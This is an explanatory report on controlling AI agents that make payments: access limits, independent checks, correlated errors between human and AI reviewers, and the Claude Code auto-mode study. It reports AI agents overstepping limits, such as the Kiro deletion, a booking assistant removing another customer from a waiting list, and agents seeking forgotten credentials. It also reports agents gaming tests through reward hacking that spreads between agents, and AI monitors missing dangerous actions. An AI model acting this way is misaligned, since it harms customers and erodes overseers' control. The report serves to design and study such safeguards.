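According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), ABC News reported in August that an AI assistant in Australia had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym's rules permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal. A gym member presumably has no right to remove other members from a list, so the booking system should have refused the request, whether a person or an AI sent it.

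Agents can also pass work to other agents, and the authority they pass on should always be narrower than their own. If the refund agent asks a helper to examine a photograph of a damaged parcel, the helper needs access to one order for a few minutes and does not need permission to make payments. The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and would allow delegation without approval only if it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. *Provable Authority*, by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) of the company ChainIT, which sells such a system, similarly separates the record of an agent's identity from the record of what a person has authorised it to do.

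The refund agent's helpers have to draw on one shared spending limit. If the agent gives ten helpers a limit of $200 each, none of them has more authority than the agent itself, but together they could pay $2,000 on a single request.

The agencies also suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". At the retailer, a reader could open the customer's message, and a separate actuator that never sees the message could make the payment. Instructions hidden in the message would then reach only the reader, which cannot pay. The reader might still pass on a false claim, so the actuator would have to check the returns log itself.

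### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report that made the incident public two months later. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

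Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper had described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

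Amazon blames the access settings and its critics blame the AI, but the two explanations are compatible. An engineer had more access than intended, and Kiro, the AI agent, reportedly had the same access. Amazon is right that a person could have deleted the environment by hand. But if Kiro had had its own identity, without permission to delete a live system, the mistake in the engineer's permissions would not have let it delete the environment.

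Amazon also points out that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. But the developers who use Kiro configure what it may do, so authorisation does not necessarily involve a second person. The request gives the engineer a useful chance to notice a mistake, but it does not separate duties.

After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. If a colleague approves only the engineer's request for access, an agent could decide to delete something an hour later without that colleague knowing.

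In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relayed a Financial Times report of a stricter rule, under which senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. It says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

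Restricting an agent's own access does not stop employees from acting on its bad advice. Futurism reports that in a similar incident at Meta that March, an agent posted inaccurate technical advice on an internal forum and an employee acted on it. The agent changed nothing itself, but for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they were not approved to view. The protection in such a case is to prevent any employee from opening up sensitive data alone, regardless of where the idea came from.

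### Emergency access

Strict access rules will sometimes block work that is both urgent and legitimate. Suppose the service that checks the refund agent's permissions fails on a Saturday. The agent should stop, because otherwise an attacker could get past the check by breaking it. After four hours, about 670 customers are waiting and the permissions team is at home. If the retailer has no plan, someone will probably find and use an administrator's password. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* sensibly recommends that firms plan the manual fallback in advance, including who authorises it and what evidence they must keep.

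A common solution is an emergency account, often called a break-glass account. The retailer could require two people from different departments to open it, limit it to refunds of up to $50, and make it close automatically after two hours. Opening it would alert the finance director, and on Monday someone who had not used it would check every refund. If staff open it every week, either the normal process is too slow or the agent's permissions are wrong.

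The agent must not be able to open this account. NIST warns that agents may look for several routes to a goal and may find forgotten credentials that give them more access than anyone intended. Adding access should therefore require two people, even in an emergency, although one person can still remove it.

### Organisations with too few people

A shop with four employees cannot give every duty to a different person. Suppose it uses an agent that pays ten refunds a day. The shop should first make sure that nobody who can move money can also hide the transfer, because that combination lets a theft or mistake continue indefinitely. The employee who sets up the agent might also have to approve its access, but the owner can compensate by reading the bank's own statements instead of a summary from the employee or the agent.

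Outside companies can do some of the work. The payment provider may be able to enforce a daily limit that only the owner's login can change, and it keeps its own record of every refund. An accountant can compare a sample of refunds with the returned stock each month. Auditors call these substitutes compensating controls.

Most of these checks detect a problem only after the money has gone, so the shop has to match its spending limit to how often it does reviews. With a limit of $800 a day and a weekly review, it could lose $5,600 before anyone looked. A daily review would cut that to $800, and a monthly one would raise it to $24,000.

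The shop may also not need an agent that issues refunds itself. The agencies want organisations to consider, where possible, other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. Deciding ten refunds a day takes a person about ten minutes, so the shop could let the agent recommend refunds and have an employee make the payments.

### Where official guidance stands

The joint advisory announced by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) on 1 May is the most specific official guidance so far on agents' access. It recommends separating duties between agents, but leaves organisations to work out which permissions conflict. It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A single $60 refund probably qualifies, but refunds totalling $240,000 a day may not, so a retailer that follows the advice strictly might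 limit its agent to small refunds or have people approve the payments.

NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the one on agent identity. Booth and colleagues opened it in February 2026 with a paper made up largely of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, and it hopes to eventually produce a practical guide with worked examples.

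The other project concerns control overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of safeguards to particular kinds of system. In October 2026, NIST renamed them from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five uses, including single agents and groups of agents. The only draft material for a specific use is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. For now, an organisation that deploys an agent has to write its own conflict matrix, but it can already use established standards such as OAuth 2.0 to issue narrow, short-lived credentials.

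## Checking the evidence independently

When the refund agent's developers ask for a mandate, they attach test results, and the validator has to decide how far to trust those results. Even honest developers may have tested only the kinds of request they thought of. A validator who reruns the same tests with the same tools will get the same results and repeat any mistakes in the tests. The check is useful only if the validator does some things differently and nobody on the project can prevent it.

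### Tests of independence

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers maintains IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware. Under the current edition (IEEE, 2025), a checker should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers.

Technical independence means that the checkers did not help build the system and form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own tools where they can, since a fault in a shared tool can hide the same error from both developers and checkers. At the retailer, the validator would write test requests from the returns policy, not from the developers' description of what the agent does. NASA has found technical independence worthwhile even when checking the work of excellent engineers. Problems in the software of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station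 were found well into operations, and the agency says that new methods, tools and perspectives help find problems that earlier experts miss.

A managerially independent checker decides what to examine, how and when, and reports the findings without asking the developers for permission. A validator who works for the head of the refund project is not managerially independent, even if the two have a good relationship.

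Financial independence requires someone outside the project to control the checker's budget. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, observe that large changes and critical deadlines call for more checking, but deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut it. If the refund project pays for the validator's hours, its manager can easily save money by cutting them when the project runs late in November, just before the busiest weeks for returns.

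A checker can pass all three tests and still rely on case notes that the refund agent wrote. A fourth test should therefore be whether the checker gets its facts from a source that the proposer cannot write to, such as the warehouse's parcel log.

The same test applies to the documents an agent consults. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge base in which every new document starts as a draft that agents cannot see. Only a reviewer who did not write the document can publish it. The software enforces this rule when a document's status changes, so nobody can bypass it by altering the user interface.

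Without such a rule, one of the refund agent's developers could publish a note in its knowledge base that shoes under $80 need no warehouse scan. The agent would start refunding shoes that were never returned, and a validator who consulted the same knowledge base would conclude that the refunds followed policy.

The rule applies only in what Sulpovar and colleagues call governed mode; by default, new documents reach agents immediately. Their design does not protect against a reviewer who approves false information, or against someone who impersonates a reviewer. Two reviewers could also publish each other's drafts without reading them. The rule does guarantee that a false document cannot be published without a second person's mistake or consent, and that the record includes that person's name.

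### Effective challenge

Banks have long validated other people's models, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. From 2011, the main US guidance on this was a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 keeps the older letter's central idea of effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. Standing is the easiest of these to neglect. A consultant might discover that the refund agent mishandles partial returns, but if the report goes to nobody who can delay the launch, the agent may go live with the fault. An organization can check whether a validator has standing by asking when one of the validator's findings last delayed or narrowed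 a mandate.

The guidance also advises banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail together. The retailer might have a refund agent, a fraud score and an automated reviewer that all use one courier's delivery data. If that data marks lost parcels as delivered, all three will be wrong at the same time, even though each passed its own validation.

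A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, although supervisors can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

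So the official text that defines effective challenge most clearly does not cover the systems where that definition would help most, but the idea still applies to them. In *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, published two months before the new guidance, Sharma (2026), a model risk manager at Citigroup, argues that independent validation and effective challenge remain sound for agents. Sharma sees more strain on periodic review, because an agent's behaviour may change materially between validations.

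SR 26-2 holds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. A good argument for this is that a skilled reviewer who works beside the developers may find more than a separate department that works through a checklist, and a small organisation may have no separate department.

The argument for separate reporting lines is that they strengthen the incentive to challenge a model. SR 11-7 says this incentive is greater when people are further removed from the model's development, although it also calls for banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date can help the project without falsifying anything, by testing only the easier requests or describing a serious weakness as something to address later. The new guidance mentions misaligned incentives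 between development and validation groups as a possible conflict of interest.

The rigour of a review is also hard to observe. Senior managers can easily see who a validator reports to, but they may learn that a review was superficial only after the agent has paid out money it should not have. If the agent's mandate comes up for renewal every 90 days, the validator would have to disappoint the same manager four times a year. The retailer should therefore separate the reporting lines, which costs little, and then judge the validator on the problems found. A separate line removes one reason for a weak review but does not ensure a good one.

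### What a second checker adds

When a check sometimes fails, adding a second checker helps only to the extent that it catches cases the first one misses.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the bad cases. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is p². In practice the misses are usually related, and the correlation r measures how strongly, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when the two checkers always miss the same cases.

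The formula for the general case follows from the definition of correlation. Let X be 1 when the first checker misses a bad case and 0 when that checker catches it, and let Y be the same for the second checker. Each has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The share of cases that both miss is the average of X × Y. The correlation is the amount by which this average exceeds p², divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

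**share that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)**

The retailer's agent might propose 80 bad refunds a day, which is 2% of its 4,000 requests. If each checker misses 10% of them and either checker can stop a payment, these are the results:

| Checkers | Share of bad refunds missed | Bad refunds paid per day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 8 |
| Two, r = 0 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Two, r = 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.2 |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.4 |
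| Two, r = 0.8 | 8.2% | 6.6 |
| Two, r = 1 | 10% | 8 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches only 45% of what the first one missed. The retailer would do slightly better to keep one checker and halve that checker's miss rate to 5%, perhaps by allowing more time per case.

Correlation matters even more when the checkers are good. If each misses only 1% of bad cases, two checkers with uncorrelated errors would both miss one in 10,000. With r at 0.5, they would both miss about one in 200, 50 times as many. A safety claim that multiplies two small error rates therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are uncorrelated, which few people test.

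Checkers who never communicate can still tend to miss the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one bad refund in ten comes with a convincing forged courier receipt, and each checker misses 55% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each checker's overall miss rate is still 10%, but both miss 3.25% of the bad refunds, a correlation of 0.25. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. Adding a third checker with the same training would leave many of the forgeries undetected, whereas asking the courier about the receipt would expose most of them.

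A validator can estimate the correlation between the two checkers' misses by giving both the same set of known bad cases. If each checker misses 20 of 200 cases, and 11 of those are the same, then both miss 5.5% of the cases and the correlation is about 0.5. This estimate is rough because there are so few shared misses, but it is much better than assuming zero correlation.

### Programmers, nurses and guards

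In the 1980s, software engineers tested the assumption that errors are unrelated. Some safety-critical systems ran several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and chose the output by vote. This method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more cases. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently.

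The students had worked separately, so copying does not explain the result. In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced some joint failures to programmers making the same logical mistake, and others to different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Professionals from more varied backgrounds might have done better than students working on one problem in one programming language. Several versions can still be more reliable than one, but the experiment undermined the practice of calculating that reliability as if the failures were unrelated.

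In hospitals, nurses check each other's work before giving certain medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers distinguished independent checks, in which the second nurse works out the drug and dose alone, from "primed" checks, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's medical record without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

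The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check for 3,296 of these, an independent check for 36, and an incomplete check or none for the other 231. An audit that counted signatures would have shown excellent compliance, even though almost none of the checks were independent. Among these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

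Thirty-six cases are far too few to show how well independent checks work, so the study provides evidence only against primed checks. In the same study, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to make a double check that the hospital did not require. Nurses may have paid more attention to checks they chose to make, or the doses they chose to check may have differed in a way the analysis did not capture.

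A refund clerk who sees the agent's proposal, "Approve: parcel received, customer in good standing", above the evidence is primed to agree. The retailer could hide the proposal until the clerk has recorded a decision. Deciding independently takes longer than clicking to agree, so it makes sense to hide the proposal only for a sample of cases or for large refunds.

Adding checkers can also make each checker worse. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan considers whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. One danger, which he calls social shirking, is that people or units take less care because they assume someone else will deal with the problem. Another, overcompensation, is that an organisation takes more risks because it believes its backups will protect it. Adding guards also increases the number of people who could help a thief from inside.

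In the formula, shirking raises p. If two clerks each relax because the other is there, and their miss rates rise from 10% to 20%, then at a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 12% of the bad refunds, which is more than the 10% one careful clerk would have missed. Sagan's argument rests on theory and historical cases, so it doesn't estimate how much people relax. The retailer can guard against shirking by giving each clerk a separate question to answer, such as whether the parcel arrived or whether the policy covers the claim, and by recording who missed what. Overcompensation is more likely to come from the developers, who may release a riskier change to the agent because they know someone will review its decisions.

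### Language models that make the same mistakes

An organisation that cannot afford more clerks may use a second AI model to check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

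Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that have both failed also give the same wrong answer, whereas the correlation r in the formula above describes whether two checkers fail on the same cases. This difference matters when a checker works by solving the problem again and comparing results. If two models calculate refunds of $85 and $140 when the right amount is $60, the disagreement reveals an error. If both calculate $85, the payment goes through. When the only choice is to pay or refuse, two models that are both wrong always agree.

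Buying the second model from another supplier reduces matching errors only modestly. According to the study's regression on the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with the same supplier and basic architecture would give the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions both get wrong. For models that differ in both respects, the figure is about 40%, still three times the chance rate. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a supplier made a difference of only two percentage points.

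More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even when they had different suppliers and architectures. Better models make fewer mistakes, so this doesn't make them worse checkers, but a second good model is more likely to share the mistakes they do make.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often rejected it. When models disagree, it is therefore more useful to call in a person than to count votes. All 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6% of questions, and this approach would miss any of those on which they all gave the same answer.

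*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had earlier counted 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of the models it studied got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this pattern, because good models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. Such mistakes would make models look more alike than they are, and would affect the best models most.

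Shared errors also distort the scores models give each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the other models. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was greater for models from the judge's own supplier. If the retailer lets an AI judge grade the refund agent's shadow-mode decisions, the agent's error rate may look lower than it is. The validator can correct for this by having people establish the right decision in a few hundred cases and comparing the judge's grades with those decisions.

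An experiment with deliberately planted flaws gives more direct evidence about shared models. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to interpret the internal activity of another model. The researchers took one model fixated on Italian food and another fixated on military submarines, and built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but was worse at detecting its own. The same pattern appeared in a further 20 models, each with a secret word. These were small artificial quirks, but a checker built from the same flawed model as the agent seems likely to have trouble detecting the flaw they share.

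### What AI checkers do well and badly

AI checkers are fast and inexpensive enough to review every decision. In a study of automated grading for open-ended answers, the research institute RAND found that its best AI grader did as well as, and sometimes better than, a small preliminary group of human non-experts, using several orders of magnitude less time and money. A person might review 200 of the refund agent's decisions in a day, while an AI checker could review all 4,000. Even a mediocre check of every case may find a pattern that a careful check of one case in 20 misses.

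AI reviewers do best when the rule is clear and the evidence is in front of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave an AI reviewer code in which other agents had cheated on a programming task. The instructions stated the rule, and the violation was visible in the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. It used the same model as the cheating agents, so a check can still be useful when both sides share a model.

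Judging whether a plan is good is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

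With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Being good at carrying out tasks does not seem to make a model good at judging research plans.

The comparison may be unfair to both the researchers and the model. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. The benchmark measures agreement with experts' preferences, and experts can prefer a proposal that would fail.

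A validator does both kinds of work. Checking whether each refund has a matching warehouse scan is like spotting forbidden code, and the retailer can reasonably leave most of it to software. Deciding whether the developers' tests would reveal a dangerous weakness is more like judging a research proposal. For now, a person should make that decision, even if an AI model suggests tests that the developers left out.

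### How cheating spreads between agents

The correlation between two agents can also change after someone has measured it. In Vaid's 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, nearly every agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited code written specially to pass the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, which is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

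When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automated check labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents used the same model under the same rule, so the difference came from what they had seen of each other's work.

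Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Although the AI reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests future research on whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

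A warning helped if it came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the record labelled as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

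Results differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The experiments also made cheating unusually tempting, because no program could pass the visible tests honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A refund agent can usually refuse a claim or refer it to a person without failing at its job. But if the retailer's software measures the agent by closed cases, and the agent's shared notes record that "customer confirms posting" was enough to close one, other copies of the agent may start closing cases on the customer's word too.

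Two checkers may therefore show a low correlation when a validator tests them separately, but a higher one once they share a record. The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping checkers out of the agents' shared notes and starting each check in a fresh session. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

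### When two agents count as one party

A "reviewer" agent is not a second party if the refund agent's team can reconfigure it. Even under a separate owner, it may fail together with the refund agent. If the two use the same model, a phrase that misleads one will probably mislead the other, and an update from the supplier can change both at once. If they read the same order record, one false entry is enough to mislead both, even if their models differ.

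Each kind of diversity protects against different mistakes:

| What differs from the refund agent | What the check can now catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Misreadings peculiar to the agent's model | Mistakes common to most models, and false records |
| Data | False or outdated entries in the records the agent reads | A misunderstanding of the returns policy |
| Method, such as a database query | Persuasive stories from customers | Situations that the query's author did not foresee |
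| Owner | One team's decision to weaken both the agent and the check | Honest mistakes that both owners would make |

Using different data is often the most cost-effective way to make a check independent. A customer who claims to have posted a parcel may convince two language models from different suppliers, because both have only the customer's message to go on. A simple query of the warehouse log would find no scan of the parcel, however convincing the message. *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) suggests that dividing work between proposing, executing and checking agents may reduce correlated error when the agents have access to different information. The paper offers this only as a conjecture and is mostly about what AI designers can learn from squirrels. Nobody seems to have measured how much different data lowers r for agents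 that handle payments.

Before counting a second agent as a second party, the validator can look for any single event that would make both agents wrong, such as an edit to shared instructions, a false record, a model update or an order from one manager. The agents may be independent for some of these events but not others. For example, using two models from different suppliers under one manager protects against a bad update, but not against that manager wanting refunds approved faster.

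The retailer might have the logistics department run the warehouse query on every refund request, and have a model from another supplier read the customer's message without seeing the refund agent's decision. A clerk outside the refund team would then examine the cases where either check conflicts with the agent's decision. The clerk also needs to examine a random sample of the cases where all three agree, because a mistake common to all three produces no disagreement.

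## Approving individual actions

A refund agent that has passed validation will still propose some bad refunds, and the retailer can stop them most reliably before it sends the money. A person cannot review all 4,000 requests a day, so the retailer must decide which actions need approval and who or what approves them.

An organization could ask a person to read the case and decide whether to approve an AI agent's proposed action. It could instead have the action reviewed by a separate AI model that had no part in proposing it, or leave the decision to a fixed software rule that the agent cannot change, such as one that rejects any refund above $200.

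### Rules, AI reviewers and people

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it covers only the situations its author foresaw.

The rule has to be enforced outside the model, because a written instruction to the model is much weaker. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 cases five times. The models let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. The scoring was strict, counting a request for a person's approval as permission because the agent might answer its own request. The models were also inconsistent. The five answers to a case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

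An AI reviewer can read a complaint and weigh circumstances that the rules don't cover. It costs more than a rule, though usually less than a clerk. In Jing's test the models averaged $0.22 per decision, or $880 a day for 4,000 refunds, and the most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. A person is slower than a rule or an AI reviewer, but can phone the warehouse, notice when the returns policy itself produces an absurd result, and answer for the decision.

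*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sensibly applies rules that forbid an action first, then rules that allow one, and sends whatever remains to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. The retailer can have an AI reviewer check the remaining actions before they reach the person. It should also consider how novel a request is, because the rules and the validator's tests reveal little about kinds of requests that nobody anticipated.

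| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Size | Familiar? | Who or what approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo | None | Yes | A rule allows it |
| Refund $40, parcel scanned, amount matches the order | Sometimes | Small | Yes | A rule allows it |
| Refund $150, parcel scanned, customer disputes the item's condition | Sometimes | Medium | Yes | An AI reviewer, which can pass it to a clerk |
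| Refund $150 for part of a bulk order | Sometimes | Medium | Rarely seen | A clerk |
| Refund 600 buyers of a recalled kettle, with no parcels to scan | Hardly ever | $27,000 | New | A person approves the whole plan |
| Send a refund to a newly entered bank account | Hardly ever | Any | Yes | A rule refuses it |

The $40 refund is as hard to recover as the $150 one, but the retailer can afford to lose $40 occasionally, as long as a separate limit caps the total of small refunds.

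An irreversible action may still be safe to leave to a rule if someone has limited its reach in advance. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes Amazon software for running agents that works this way. The agent acts without review when the software can reverse the action, or when a person has already specified where it may go, for example by naming the websites the agent may contact. The retailer's rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase is a limit of this kind. It prevents strangers from receiving the money, but a customer who kept the shoes can still get a refund.

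### The Claude Code study

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need the user's approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the tests behind the change, including a comparison between people and the AI reviewer.

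Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text had changed. The AI reviewer judged the same commands.

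| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **AI reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the two totals for blocked commands and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other cells follow by subtraction. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the reviewer blocked 89%. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%: the 937 the reviewer blocked plus 6 that only the testers blocked. Adding the testers raises the share by about 0.6 percentage points. Six is a small count, but twice as many would have added only about one point.

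The testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed and 15% of those it blocked, so to some extent the same commands were hard for both. The correlation formula measures this effect, which explains only part of the result. The testers missed 86% of dangerous commands overall, so they would have caught only about 16 of the reviewer's 116 mistakes even if their misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's.

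The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

This habit of approving without reading is called approval fatigue. It develops when prompts are frequent and nearly always harmless. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are safe, so the figure proves little by itself, but the planted commands suggest that people often approve by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving because they have to deliver something, even though they trust the agent no more than before.

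Some people stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on prompts may therefore have fewer human checks than its policy suggests.

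The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no code or customers of their own at stake. An engineer who might lose a real database would probably read each command more carefully, though nobody knows how much. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are subtler.

An earlier evaluation, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a rate that would hold up 16 refunds a day at the retailer.

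Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures support the experiment's findings only weakly, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Even after these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with the study, because the testers were clicking through a long series of routine prompts, while an engineer about to change a live database may face only that one decision that day. The retailer should likewise take its clerks off routine refunds and give them fewer, harder cases.

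### What an AI reviewer should read

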